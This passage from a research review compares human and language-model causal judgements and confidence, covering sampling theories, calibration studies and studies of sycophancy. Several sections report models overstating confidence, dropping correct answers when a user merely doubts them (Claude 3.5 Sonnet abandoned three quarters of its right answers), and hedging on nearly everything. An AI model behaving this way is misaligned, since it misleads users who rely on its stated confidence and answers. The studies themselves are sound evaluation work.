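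Jack never touched the bottle in either version, so his skill affects only what might have happened. Its influence on people's ratings is hard to explain if they think of causes only as things that physically act on other things. Both rules explained 36% of the variation in ratings, but effect size was modestly better at predicting answers left out of the fitting. The study did not measure confidence, so it doesn't show whether necessity-sufficiency is still the better predictor of confidence in this case.

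The most important change in recent models is in which possibilities people imagine. O'Neill and colleagues' model draws each imagined round from the usual probabilities, as if Joe's actual draw had no effect on what comes to mind. In more recent models, people imagine possibilities closer to what actually happened. Quillien and Lucas combined this idea with effect size, using the extended structural model. It mixes each background event's usual probability with its probability given what happened, in proportions set by a number called stability. If people normally cook bacon on half of all days but did cook it today, a stability of one half means that 75% of the imagined days include bacon.

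The change could matter a good deal for confidence. Because Joe drew both a blue and a green ball, a stability of one half would raise the share of imagined rounds in which he draws blue from 60% to 80%. The share in which he draws green would rise from 30% to 65% in one case and from 80% to 90% in the other. When Joe needs both balls, the standard deviations from necessity-sufficiency become 0.34 and 0.38 instead of 0.32 and 0.47, so people who think this way should be almost equally confident in the two cases. That would fit the small changes in the experiment better, but one worked example doesn't establish it, and ratings crowded near the top of the slider would also produce small changes.

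Rehder, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, compared ways people might do this mixing. One new model, the exogenous sampler, starts from what actually happened and changes the background conditions step by step. The imagined situations still resemble the real one after a few steps, but follow the usual probabilities after very many. A second new model changes the visible events themselves instead. The researchers taught 47 New York University students how four hormones in mice affect one another and described individual mice. They then asked questions such as how likely one hormone would have been if another had been absent, and to what extent one hormone was present because of another.

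The extended structural model best described about 40% of the students, the exogenous sampler 29%, and the other new model only 10%. A model that does not use what actually happened to the mouse best described the remaining 21%. The two leading models had correlations of about 0.95 with the average answers to both kinds of question. For individual students, the average correlation fell to 0.73 for questions about which hormone was responsible and 0.64 for questions about what would have happened. O'Neill and colleagues' confidence results are also correlations with averages, so they too may overstate how well a model fits individuals.

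Rehder and colleagues did not ask the students how confident they were. But a model that builds an answer from a limited number of steps should sometimes give different answers to the same question, so it also predicts how much a person's answers will vary. Researchers can measure that variation directly, without assuming a formula for it. In *Models of Variability in Probabilistic Causal Judgments*, Kolvoort, Davis and colleagues (2024) asked each person the same causal question 20 times, disguising the repetition by changing the subject matter or asking about the absence of something instead of its presence. They analysed the answers of 29 people, who gave probabilities from 0% to 100%.

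When the same person answered what was really the same question twice, the two answers differed by about 11 percentage points on average with incomplete information and about 14 with full information. Unlike the variation in O'Neill and colleagues' yes/no scores, this variation did not follow the average answer. Some of it may come from rounding and guessing rather than from imagining different possibilities, since *Models of Variability in Probabilistic Causal Judgments* also found that allowing for rounding and guessing improved the models' fit. Adding a confidence slider to this design would show whether people feel less sure of the answers they change most.

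## Do AI systems' causal judgements and confidence follow the human pattern?

Psychologists usually present their causal puzzles as short texts, so researchers can give the same puzzles to a language model and compare its answers with people's. These researchers mostly ask the model what caused an outcome or how likely something is, and rarely ask how sure it is of its answer.

### Rule-breakers and rare events

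A merry-go-round horse can hold only one child. Suzy is already on it when Billy, who isn't allowed to get on, climbs on too, and the horse breaks under their combined weight. Most people say that Billy caused it to break, although Suzy's weight mattered just as much. In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) took 144 causal stories like this one from 20 research papers, collected 25 yes/no answers to each from an online crowd, and put the same questions to 12 language models.

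These questions have no right answer apart from what people say, so Nie and colleagues report "agreement" rather than "accuracy". They labelled a story ambiguous if people were close to evenly split. The labels "yes", "no" and "ambiguous" were about equally common, so random guessing would match people about a third of the time. GPT-4 did best, at 43%. It doesn't seem to have misread the stories. When the researchers checked its explanations for ten causal stories where it disagreed with people, it had the facts right in all ten, while a much smaller model got them wrong in eight of its ten.

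Probabilities for "yes" and "no" were also available for some of the models. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which had extra training on human preferences, agreed with people slightly more often than its predecessor (41% against 38%, within the margin of error), but the average error in its probabilities was larger (0.41 against 0.31). Alpaca-7B's answers were no better than guesses, yet it had the lowest error, 0.28, presumably because its probabilities stayed near 50% on every question.

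People were about 25 percentage points more likely to call an event a cause if it was abnormal. This effect was even larger in text-davinci-003 and absent in the smallest models. People also blame events that break a rule more than events that are only unusual. GPT-4 and Claude v1 did the same, but text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT did the opposite.

None of this tests the most distinctive prediction of the sampling theories, which is that people judge a rare event to be more of a cause when the outcome needed both causes and less of one when either was enough. Nie and colleagues labelled the stories by causal structure, but they measured the effect of each factor averaged over all the others, and averaging over both kinds of story can hide this reversal. A model could also have learned to favour abnormal causes from the many texts in which people blame whoever broke the rules.

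Newer models have not clearly moved closer to people. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* tested models on 1,093 yes/no stories, where always answering "yes" would score 54%. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored 64%. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which reason at length before they answer, did worst, at 57% and 55%. Four people who tried 100 of the stories averaged 66%. R1's score rose to 70% when it had to follow a fixed procedure, based on theories of causation, for checking whether each event was necessary, sufficient, abnormal or intended. These scores are only a rough guide to agreement with people, because GPT-4o wrote 930 of the stories by adapting older ones, and each new story kept the old one's answer.

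### Two causes of the same effect

Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, asked for probabilities instead of yes/no answers. In one of their invented worlds, high urbanization causes high social mobility, and so does low interest in religion. Given some facts about a society, such as low mobility and low urbanization, the respondent rates from 0 to 100 how likely it is that interest in religion is low. Forty-eight students had answered 11 questions of this kind for an earlier experiment. The researchers gave the same questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro, with the temperature set to 0 so that the models almost always picked the most probable next word.

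No particular number is correct, because the stories don't specify how common or how strong the causes are, but some patterns of answers are wrong whatever those values are. The two causes are independent, so learning that one is present should not change the probability of the other unless the effect is known to have happened. Suppose each cause is present half the time, either one always produces the effect, and nothing else does. Given the effect, each cause has a probability of 2/3. If the first cause then turns out to be absent, the second must be present. If the first turns out to be present, the probability of the second falls back to 1/2, a drop psychologists call explaining away.

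When either of two independent causes could have produced an effect, learning that one was present makes the other less likely, an inference called explaining away. People do this only weakly, and they also tend to assume that the two causes go together. GPT-4o and Claude explained away more strongly than people did. GPT-3.5 and Gemini did the opposite, treating the presence of one cause as a sign of the other. The rank correlation with people's answers was 0.63 for both Claude and GPT-4o, 0.46 for GPT-3.5 and 0.37 for Gemini.

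The models also gave more extreme answers. GPT-4o's average answers ran from 0 to 100, while people's covered a range of 66 points. To see what assumptions might lie behind the answers, Dettki and colleagues fitted a formula for the probability of the effect,

$$P(E=1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(wC_1 + wC_2 + w_E)}},$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are 1 if the cause is present and −1 if it is absent, $w$ is the strength of each cause, and $w_E$ covers everything else. The average fitted strength was 1.06 for people and 2.49 for GPT-4o, with $w_E$ at 0.91 and 0.77. With those values, the effect has a 23% chance of happening without either cause according to people, but only about 1.5% according to GPT-4o. Part of the gap may come from the equipment, since people answered with a slider that started at 50.

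Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, gave the same 11 questions to more than 20 models. They tested prior knowledge by replacing words such as "urbanization" with random strings of characters, and distraction by adding irrelevant sentences. They also compared answers given at once with answers given after step-by-step reasoning. (This is their only comparison of reasoning effort, so it doesn't show what happens as a model reasons for longer.)

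Most of the models treated the two causes as independent and explained away much more strongly than people. In the example above, the second cause is 50 points more likely when the first is absent than when it is present, while people's answers differed by about 10 points. Irrelevant text weakened explaining away in many models, and step-by-step reasoning largely restored it. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in much the same pattern under all eight combinations of conditions. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was erratic when it answered at once and far steadier when it reasoned first. The students did only the original version, so nobody knows how much the random names or the extra text would have affected their answers.

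The models differed most from people in how they treated causes that the story left out. People's answers imply that the effect sometimes happens for other reasons and that the stated causes sometimes fail. Most models gave both possibilities less weight, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were consistent with assuming that a stated cause always works and that nothing else ever produces the effect. Neither reading is wrong, because the instructions don't say whether other causes exist. In a real server failure, though, the cause may well be something that nobody logged, and an assistant that assumes the listed causes are the only possible ones will be too confident in whichever it picks.

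### Causes that are not there

*Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) used a task with a correct answer, which is rare for ratings of causal strength. A model reads a list of 20 to 100 patients showing whether each one took a medicine and whether they recovered. The recovery rate is the same with and without the medicine, for example 40% in both groups. The model then rates the medicine's effectiveness from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective). The researchers count 0 as correct because the recovery rates are equal. People given tasks like this often see an effect anyway, which psychologists call the illusion of causality.

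All three models saw effects too. The results come from 1,000 scenarios, each repeated ten times at a temperature of 1.

| Model | Average rating | Standard deviation | Share of ratings at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75.7 | 11.4 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.5 | 19.7 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 23.7 | 20.5% |

These ratings look worse than they are, partly because the scale has no room below 0, so any noise in the answers raises the average. The data also can't rule out a real effect. With ten patients in each group and 40% recovering in both, the standard error of the difference is about 22 percentage points, so a doctor who expects most medicines to work could reasonably give a small positive rating, but not a 76. The models' knowledge of real drugs doesn't explain the high ratings either, because they rated invented medicines at least as highly as established ones such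 as paracetamol. Carro and colleagues did not test people on the same lists, so the study doesn't show whether the models are more prone to the illusion than people are.

GPT-4o mini rated causal strength and wasn't asked for its confidence, so a rating of 76 also doesn't mean that it was 76% sure the medicine worked.

### The confidence question

We found no study that gave a language model both of O'Neill and colleagues' questions, one about causal strength and one about confidence in that rating. The test would be inexpensive. Combining their six stories with all the rules and probabilities gives 1,200 prompts. Running each prompt 15 times, each time in a new conversation, would give 90 pairs of ratings for every combination of rule and probabilities, about as many as the human experiment had.

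It would be better to collect more than 90 ratings for each average. People's average confidence varied by only about 0.04 across the grid, while individual ratings had a standard deviation of 0.22. If a model's ratings vary as much, an average of 90 is accurate only to within about 0.05, which is more than the whole range of people's averages. With 400 ratings, the margin shrinks to about 0.02.

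If confidence falls as the imagined scores become more spread out, the five rules for scoring causal strength predict these changes in confidence as green balls become more common.

| Rule | Joe needs both balls | Either ball wins |
|---|---|---|
| Delta P | no change | no change |
| Power PC | no change | no change |
| Crediting causality | mostly rises | mostly rises |
| Necessity-sufficiency | mostly falls | mostly rises |
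| Counterfactual effect size | rises | falls |
| *What people did* | *fell* | *rose* |

A clear trend in the opposite direction to a rule's prediction would count against that rule. For example, if a model's confidence rose with the share of green balls when Joe needed both, necessity-sufficiency would describe the model poorly. Any steady trend would count against both Delta P and Power PC. The blue balls can distinguish those two rules, because when either ball wins, Delta P predicts that confidence is lowest when half the balls in the right box are blue, while Power PC predicts no change. A model that answered "95%" to everything would fit none of the rules across both games, but its answers might be too close to the top of the scale for a pattern to show.

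The stories used in the human study are public, so a model may have read them along with the results. The test therefore needs new stories with the same structure. A model's confidence may also simply follow the strength rating it gives first, as people's may have done. With a model, unlike a person, researchers can check this by writing the rating into the conversation themselves, say 70 out of 100 every time, and changing only the probabilities. If confidence stops varying, it was probably following the rating.

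Comparisons between models and people should cover the full spread of answers, not only the averages. *Confidence and gradation in causal judgment* found that people's ratings cluster at a few points on the scale. If half of the people answer 1 and half answer 0.4, a model that always answers 0.7 matches their average but gives an answer that none of them gave. Asking a model to play different characters may not produce this variety. When Nie and colleagues tried it, the characters made little difference to the model's causal judgements.

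*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (Mao, 2026) comes closest to providing evidence on this question. It tested three small open models, Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each model repeatedly called a software tool that occasionally failed. In one condition, the model had to explain every failure immediately and state its confidence from 0 to 100. Average confidence was about 53% when one call in five failed, and 90%, 73% and 83% at the three lowest failure rates, the last of which was one in 10,000.

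The apparent link between rarity and confidence is probably not real. The high averages seem to include a reading taken near the start of each run, before anything had gone wrong, when the models' stated confidence was always 100%. For failures alone, confidence averaged 61%, 49% and 50% at the three lowest failure rates. A curve fitted to individual failures explained less than 1% of the variation in confidence.

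The averages also combine three models that responded very differently. When the researcher told the models directly that a call had failed, Llama gave a confidence of 0 every time, and Qwen stayed around 90 at the lowest rates. Mistral jumped between roughly 0 and 90 or more.

Even a solid trend would be little evidence for or against the sampling theories, because the rare event in this study is the failure, which is the effect to explain, while the theories make predictions about rare causes. Mao also did not measure whether the explanations were right, and says the design can't show whether the numbers reflect calibration or just a habit of style.

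### Two kinds of sampling

The word "sampling" can be confusing here because it has two meanings. Agreement-based confidence comes from sampling a model's answers, whereas in the theory of human judgement, a person samples possible worlds many times before giving a single answer. *Plural Causes* (2026) describes this as checking how robustly the effect depends on the cause as background conditions vary.

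The theory bases confidence on how much the scores of the imagined rounds vary within one judgement, whereas agreement measures how much the final rating varies between judgements. In the earlier example where Joe needs both balls and 80% of those in the left box are green, the average score under necessity-sufficiency was 0.68. A model that calculated this average exactly would answer 0.68 every time, so its agreement would be perfect even though the scores of the imagined rounds vary a great deal. Another model could give varying answers without considering any possibilities, by picking numbers between 0.5 and 0.9 at random.

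If a model builds each answer from a few imagined rounds, the spread of its repeated answers should rise and fall across the grid with the standard deviation of the scores. The proposed experiment could check this, but a match would not prove that the model works this way, because ratings near either end of a scale also have less room to vary.

How closely a model's repeated answers agree also depends on settings unrelated to causes, such as temperature. Lowering the temperature to 0 makes a model give almost the same answer every time without changing what it has learned about lightning or fires. In the contingency study, GPT-4o mini's ratings varied the least of the three models' but were the furthest from the right answer.

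In their first study, Dettki and colleagues fitted four AI models' answers with the mutation sampler, a theory of human reasoning in which people start by imagining everything present or everything absent and then change one thing at a time. Someone who stops after a few steps has mostly imagined worlds in which the causes occur together, which would explain why people treat independent causes as linked. Adding this process improved the fit for three of the four models. Those fits used an average of two to five steps, compared with about four for people.

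The models gave all of those answers at a temperature of 0, with almost no random sampling. A theory about sampling possibilities still described the answers well, but that fit is not evidence that the models imagine possibilities step by step. The improvement in fit was large only for GPT-3.5 and Gemini, the two models that treated the causes as linked, and any process that produces the same error might fit as well.

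Better evidence would come from changing what could have happened in a story while keeping what did happen the same. People's ratings of who spilled a bottle changed with the skill of a bystander who never touched it. If a model's ratings changed in the same way on stories that couldn't have been in its training data, that would at least show that its answers depend on what could have happened, which repeating the original question would not show.

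## How well does stated confidence track accuracy on claims about what causes what?

Unlike ratings of causal strength, claims that one kind of thing causes another can be checked against an answer key. Kumar and colleagues ran the largest test of stated confidence on such general causal claims, using 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) and six published causal graphs. The graphs cover respiratory disease, river ecology, COVID vaccination, coal gasifier failures, liver disease, and nerve and muscle disorders. The models come from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Phi families, have between 4 and 72 billion parameters, and are all well behind the best current systems.

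For each ordered pair of variables (A, B), the researchers asked each model whether A directly causes B and how confident it was, from 0 to 100%. The six graphs contain 41,354 ordered pairs, and each model got every pair in five versions of the prompt, for a total of about 2.5 million questions.

The word "directly" makes the task hard. In the chain from viral exposure to infection to a positive test, three variables give six questions.

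| Does the first directly cause the second? | Type of pair | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure, infection | direct | yes |
| Infection, positive test | direct | yes |
| Exposure, positive test | indirect | no |
| Infection, exposure | reversed | no |
| Positive test, infection | reversed | no |
| Positive test, exposure | other | no |

Real graphs are much sparser than this chain. Only 494 of the 41,354 pairs have an arrow, about 1.2%, so a program that always answered "no" would be right almost 99% of the time.

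The models answered "yes" far too often, wrongly classifying 40.0% of indirect pairs and 36.0% of reversed pairs as direct causes, compared with 28.2% of the other unlinked pairs. This is roughly what we would expect if the models were better at detecting that two things are connected than at determining how. The models stated at least 80% confidence in 80.8% of their errors on indirect pairs, 84.6% of those on reversed pairs, and 78.4% of those on the other unlinked pairs. Their stated confidence when wrong was therefore similar across all three groups, even though they made errors more often on indirect and reversed pairs.

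Measuring calibration requires counting right answers as well as wrong ones, so the share of errors made with high confidence isn't enough, but the published counts allow a rough estimate. The models gave about 560,000 wrong "yes" answers with at least 80% confidence. If every model had found every arrow in the graphs under every prompt, with at least 80% confidence each time, there would be fewer than 30,000 right "yes" answers. So at most 5% of the "yes" answers given with that much confidence could have matched the graphs.

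The nerve and muscle graph supplies 83% of the pairs behind that figure, and its 186 variables have code-like names. When each graph counts equally, about a quarter of the larger models' "yes" answers match arrows in the graphs, ranging from 61% for respiratory disease (which several of the models may have memorized) to 2% for nerves and muscles. Some of the claimed links missing from the graphs may be real causes that the experts left out, but for 80% confidence to be right, about four in five of the claimed links would have to be real.

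A more important reservation is that nobody told the models how few of the pairs were causally linked. A person who asks an assistant whether A causes B usually has some reason to suspect it, so a model trained on such questions may treat a link as likely here too. The worked examples in two of the prompts made this worse, because three of the five had the answer "yes". With those examples and a request for reasoning, the models made high-confidence errors on 42.5% of the other unlinked pairs, compared with 9.5% when they saw only the variables' names. The experiment is good evidence against using a model's confidence to scan every possible pair in a graph, but weaker evidence about cases where a doctor asks about one plausible cause.

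Asking about each direction separately might also produce too many "yes" answers, since a model can say both that A causes B and that B causes A. Kumar and colleagues therefore had four of the models choose between "A causes B", "B causes A" and "no direct link". This didn't reliably help. On the nerve and muscle graph, Llama 3.3 70B still claimed a link for 91.0% of the unlinked pairs, while Phi-4 did so for 13.2%.

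### What does "No, 5%" mean?

The study compared stated confidence with token-probability confidence, agreement across the five prompts given to a single model, and agreement across models given the same prompt. It reports results separately for the seven smaller models (up to 14 billion parameters) and the five larger ones.

| Models | Source of confidence | ECE (squared gaps) | Brier score | AUROC | Accuracy |
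|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Stated | 0.229 | 0.364 | 0.358 | 71% |
| Smaller | Token probability | 0.226 | 0.354 | 0.611 | 55% |
| Smaller | Agreement across prompts | 0.038 | 0.176 | 0.661 | 76% |
| Smaller | Agreement across models | 0.019 | 0.149 | 0.692 | 79% |
| Larger | Stated | 0.205 | 0.320 | 0.448 | 79% |
| Larger | Token probability | 0.217 | 0.346 | 0.582 | 62% |
| Larger | Agreement across prompts | 0.016 | 0.127 | 0.772 | 82% |
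| Larger | Agreement across models | 0.024 | 0.139 | 0.704 | 82% |

The larger models' stated confidence typically differs from their accuracy by roughly 45 percentage points. This estimate is the square root of the study's ECE, which squares each gap between confidence and accuracy.

Both AUROC figures for stated confidence are below 0.5, the score expected from guessing, so wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than right ones. Doing worse than guessing requires some systematic reason for the high confidence in wrong answers.

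The wording of the question could make a model's calibration look worse than it is. Three of the five prompts ask for "your confidence (0-100%) that A directly causes B". A model that thinks a link very unlikely could reasonably reply "No, 5%", meaning a 5% chance of a link. But the scoring formula takes the number as confidence in the answer, so it treats the reply as only 5% confidence in "no". If there is no link, the reply gets a squared error of 0.9025 instead of 0.0025. In such cases, a model that answers this way scores worse the more certain it is that there is no link.

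At least some of the models read the question this way. When Llama 3.3 70B saw only the variable names from the coal gasifier graph, it found none of the 39 links, but it almost always said "no", so well over 90% of its answers were right. Its Brier score was 0.967, close to the worst possible. To get both results, it must have written numbers near zero beside its right answers. Other models seem to have understood the same words differently. With this prompt, ECE averaged 0.68 for Qwen3-32B but only 0.04 for Qwen2.5-72B.

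The appendix reports stated confidence separately for each prompt. Averaged over models and graphs, the results are:

| Prompt | Asks for confidence | Worked examples | ECE, smaller / larger | AUROC, smaller / larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | "that A directly causes B" | no | 0.38 / 0.44 | 0.33 / 0.36 |
| Names and definitions | "that A directly causes B" | no | 0.33 / 0.38 | 0.31 / 0.37 |
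| Examples | "that A directly causes B" | yes | 0.18 / 0.04 | 0.28 / 0.46 |
| Reasoning | with no further wording | no | 0.09 / 0.06 | 0.51 / 0.60 |
| Examples and reasoning | with no further wording | yes | 0.16 / 0.10 | 0.36 / 0.44 |

The ambiguous wording accounts for most of the very high ECE. ECE is highest for the two prompts that have this wording and no worked examples. It falls when the prompt includes examples, which have replies such as "No, 90%" that show the model that the number refers to its answer. It also falls when the prompt simply asks for a confidence. That prompt asks for reasoning too, which may also affect ECE, though its template puts the answer and the confidence before the reasoning.

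The examples don't fix the poor AUROC and may even have lowered it. The three "yes" examples have confidences of 93%, 95% and 98%, and the two "no" examples have 88% and 90%. In these graphs, most "yes" answers are wrong and most "no" answers are right. A model that copied the pattern would give nearly all its wrong answers slightly higher confidence than its right ones. This would push AUROC towards zero even if there were nothing unusual about how the model estimates its own reliability.

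The reasoning-only prompt avoids both problems, so it is probably the fairest guide to what these models can do. With this prompt, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers no better than guessing in the smaller models, and only a little better in the larger ones. An ECE of 0.06 still means a typical gap of about 25 points between stated confidence and accuracy. Individual models also differed widely from the averages, with an AUROC of 0.87 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.82 for Phi-4 but below 0.5 for five of the 12 models.

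The finding about "yes" answers still holds, because when a model answers "yes", the probability that A directly causes B is also the probability that the answer is right. The overconfident links are therefore real errors, but the headline AUROC figures of 0.358 and 0.448 are not good evidence that models are more confident when they are wrong. A better test would be to ask every model how likely its answer is to be correct. The three-way prompt did include a request for confidence "in the selected label", but the study used it only to compare the graphs the models produced.

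### Does agreement do better?

Token-probability confidence was poorly calibrated in the same experiment, and again the measurement may be partly responsible. Under the reasoning prompt, Gemma 4 31B had an ECE of 0.984 and a Brier score of 0.992 on the nerve and muscle graph, exactly what a program would score by answering "yes" to all 34,410 pairs with 100% confidence. Yet Gemma's written answers were mostly "no". Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-8B had the same scores under that prompt. Presumably the researchers read the probabilities at a point in the text where they had little to do with the final answer. Kim and Kang's finding that the preceding text can change the probability of an identical answer makes this explanation more plausible.

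A common repair for overconfident token probabilities is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant $T$ before turning them into probabilities. For a yes/no question,

$$c_{\text{yes}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}})/T}}.$$

If "yes" leads "no" by 4 points, the confidence is 98% at $T = 1$, 88% at $T = 2$ and 73% at $T = 4$. Raising $T$ lowers confidence in every answer, but never below 50%, so the answers themselves don't change. They also keep their order from least to most confident, so scaling doesn't help identify which ones are wrong. Kumar and colleagues found that raising $T$ improved Gemma 4 31B's ECE and Brier score but made little difference to Qwen2.5-72B's. AUROC barely moved for either model.

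*CausalGuard* (2026) already uses a model's yes/no token probabilities as a first guess at how likely each causal link is. It keeps these guesses strictly between 0 and 1 and uses them only to propose candidate graphs. Both precautions seem wise if a model can assign full confidence to 34,410 links in a graph that has only 273.

Agreement did better than stated confidence on every measure for all six graphs. The researchers report that none of the differences were statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, but this design could not have produced a significant result. The test compared six pairs of scores, one for each graph, and the smallest p-value that six pairs can produce is 2/2⁶, or about 0.031. Correcting for six comparisons multiplies that by six, to 0.1875, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The lack of significance is therefore not evidence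 that agreement is no better than stated confidence.

The comparison between agreement across prompts and stated confidence calls for caution, because the ambiguous prompts made stated confidence look worse than it was. On the reasoning prompt alone, the larger models' stated confidence has an AUROC of 0.60 rather than 0.45, still below the 0.77 for agreement. Agreement is also scored on the majority answer, while stated confidence is scored on a single reply. The majority answer was right more often, and higher accuracy by itself tends to improve a Brier score. Since most pairs have no arrow, a model that answers "no" to every prompt will also have full agreement and usually be right.

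Agreement between prompts is somewhat useful as a filter. When the researchers kept only the links that at least four of the five prompts supported, the larger models' graphs lost 44.7% of their links, and the share of correct links (those in the published graph) rose from 25.0% to 33.1%. The F1 score, which balances finding true links against claiming false ones, hardly changed (0.314 before and 0.310 after) because the filter also removed some true links.

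A model's answers can also be consistent but wrong. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues gave models several paraphrases of the same sentence and found that, depending on the model, 60–75% of questions got mostly the same wrong answer across the paraphrases. They take this as a sign that the sentences are ambiguous, but a weak model that tends to give one answer whatever the wording would produce the same pattern.

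### Recognizing a causal claim in a sentence

Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues tested whether seven small, older models could distinguish direct causes, conditional causes ("may reduce"), correlations and unrelated findings in sentences from medical abstracts. They measured confidence as the token probability of the label the model chose.

The three Pythia models, which had no instruction tuning, did no better than guessing, but their confidence was suitably low, typically 30–35%. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was the most accurate, at 32.8%, but gave most of its answers a probability above 95%. Its expected calibration error (ECE), the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.493.

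Even that best score is lower than a program would have achieved by always choosing "no relationship", the label for about 42% of the original sentences. Conditional claims were the hardest, with an average accuracy of 19%, compared with 31% for direct ones. A model that can't tell "reduces" from "may reduce" in someone else's sentence may also misjudge how firmly to state its own claims. Having seen the abstracts in training made little difference. Half of the sentences came from abstracts in the Pythia models' training data and half from abstracts published too late to be in it, and accuracy differed by less than 1.5 percentage points.

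Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning creates overconfidence, and they present the Qwen model as their most striking case. They describe it as instruction-tuned but call it "qwen-7b-base", and "base" normally means a model without such tuning. If the name is right, their most accurate model was very overconfident without instruction tuning, which is evidence against their conclusion. The fairer comparison is between Pythia and its tuned version, Dolly. The 7-billion-parameter pair shows the same pattern as the 12-billion-parameter pair, with ECE rising from 0.131 to 0.363 at about the same accuracy. This supports the conclusion for one family of models, which could hardly do the task.

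### Misleading names and doubtful users

A model that bases its confidence on evidence should not change its conclusion when only irrelevant details change. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, invented data on a drink and people's health, and called the drink either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". The data showed that the drink was beneficial in some versions and harmful in others. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial in all four combinations of name and data. Each model was therefore right in two cases out of four, the same rate expected from guessing.

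In another example, the researchers gave models real figures on research grants in the Netherlands and asked whether the figures showed bias in favour of men. Every model they tried got it wrong. Some took the raw difference in success rates as bias, and others attributed it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the combined data disappears or reverses within each group. A proper analysis shows no statistical evidence of bias in any discipline, and Simpson's paradox is not the explanation, because women did not apply disproportionately to the more competitive fields.

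The main part of the study covers 15 such pitfalls. Each has five versions of the question, ranging from one that names the variable to adjust for to one with no hints. The best of ten models, OpenAI's o4-mini, earned 41% of the available marks when it answered directly and 43% when it could write code to analyse the data. Without code, its score fell from 61% on the easiest versions to 18% on the hardest. The models were not asked how sure they were. The paper calls the average mark "causal reliability", but that mark measures the quality of the analysis. It also calls some of the wrong answers confident, which describes how they read.

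Users can also challenge an answer without adding evidence. Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, gave five models 304 short cases, each proposing an intervention, and asked whether the causal reasoning was valid. The user then replied that the answer was probably wrong and told the model to think again, whether or not it was right.

| Model | Right at first | Right after the challenge | Wrong answers changed | Right answers abandoned |
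|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 61.8% | 87.2% | 100% | 20.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.8% | 84.5% | 64.9% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98.0% | 61.5% | 33.3% | 37.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.7% | 27.3% | 100% | 75.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 81.6% | 20.7% | 5.4% | 75.8% |

Chang measured how often models changed their answers, not their stated confidence, but the two are related. If a model can distinguish its less reliable answers, it should change a much larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones. GPT-5.2 and GPT-3.5 both did, and GPT-3.5's accuracy rose by 25 points. Claude 3.5 Haiku changed a larger share of its right answers. Some of the percentages for wrong answers are based on very few cases, since GPT-4 Turbo made only six mistakes in the first round and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made ten.

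Claude 3.5 Sonnet's first answers were right 96.7% of the time, but it abandoned three quarters of those right answers when a user expressed doubt. It wasn't asked how confident it was. Had it said 95%, the reversals wouldn't prove that figure wrong, because calibration concerns the first answer. The model may have learned to give way to users, so asking "are you sure?" could reveal more about its tendency to defer than about whether its causal claim is correct. Oddly, a user who argued for the faulty reasoning had almost no effect on most of the models.

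Some models in this study erred towards rejecting causes. On a separate set of claims, Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected 60% of the valid causal ones and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%, while GPT-4 Turbo accepted them all. When asked what would have happened had events gone differently, GPT-5.2 answered "conditional", meaning that the story leaves the matter open, 92% of the time. Chang describes this as paralysis, but a breakdown of errors on the same questions attributes only 15% of its answers to excessive hedging, which is hard to reconcile with the 92%. Still, a model that hedges on nearly everything, like one that is certain of everything, doesn't help users identify the uncertain cases.

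### What about current frontier models?

Better models get more causal questions right. In *EconCausal*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025) collected findings from leading economics and finance journals and asked 19 models to predict each one from a description of the setting. For example, a model might be asked whether a higher minimum wage in a given place and period raised employment, lowered it, had no significant effect or had mixed effects. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered about 83% of the questions correctly, Claude Opus 4.6 about 75% and GPT-5.2 about 73%.

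The models did much worse when a study had found no significant effect. Averaged over the models and tasks, they were right on only 19% of these cases, compared with 78% of positive effects and 64% of negative ones. Models also included false links in the causal graphs and rated useless medicines as effective, so they seem to infer effects too often.

The accuracy may partly come from good guessing. Leading journals mostly publish studies that found an effect, so "there was an effect" is the best guess when a question gives no clear sign either way. Also, finding no significant effect doesn't prove that there is none, since the study may have been too small to detect it.

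In a supplementary analysis, Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4o's confidence was poorly calibrated on findings of no effect and mixed effects. If they grouped the questions by what the studies found, as they seem to have done, even a perfectly calibrated model would appear poorly calibrated. For example, if 80% of findings are positive and a model answers "positive" with 80% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated over the whole set but always wrong on the studies that found no effect. A fair test has to group answers by something known in advance, such as the model's stated confidence.

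Evidence from one setting can also mislead a model about another. In a second task, Lee and colleagues showed the models a finding from a related study before asking about a new one. When the two studies' findings differed, average accuracy was 44%, about 12 percentage points lower than when the models saw only the new question. Gemini 3.1 Pro was much more accurate, at 81%.

The most recent test, *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026), grades something close to confidence by treating declining to answer as the correct response when the data cannot settle the question. Models were given an invented story, a table of data and tools to analyse it. In one story, a hidden property of the soil affects both whether farmers irrigate and how much soil they lose. With a hidden common cause like that, the data may not be enough to determine how much erosion irrigation causes, however many farms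 they cover.

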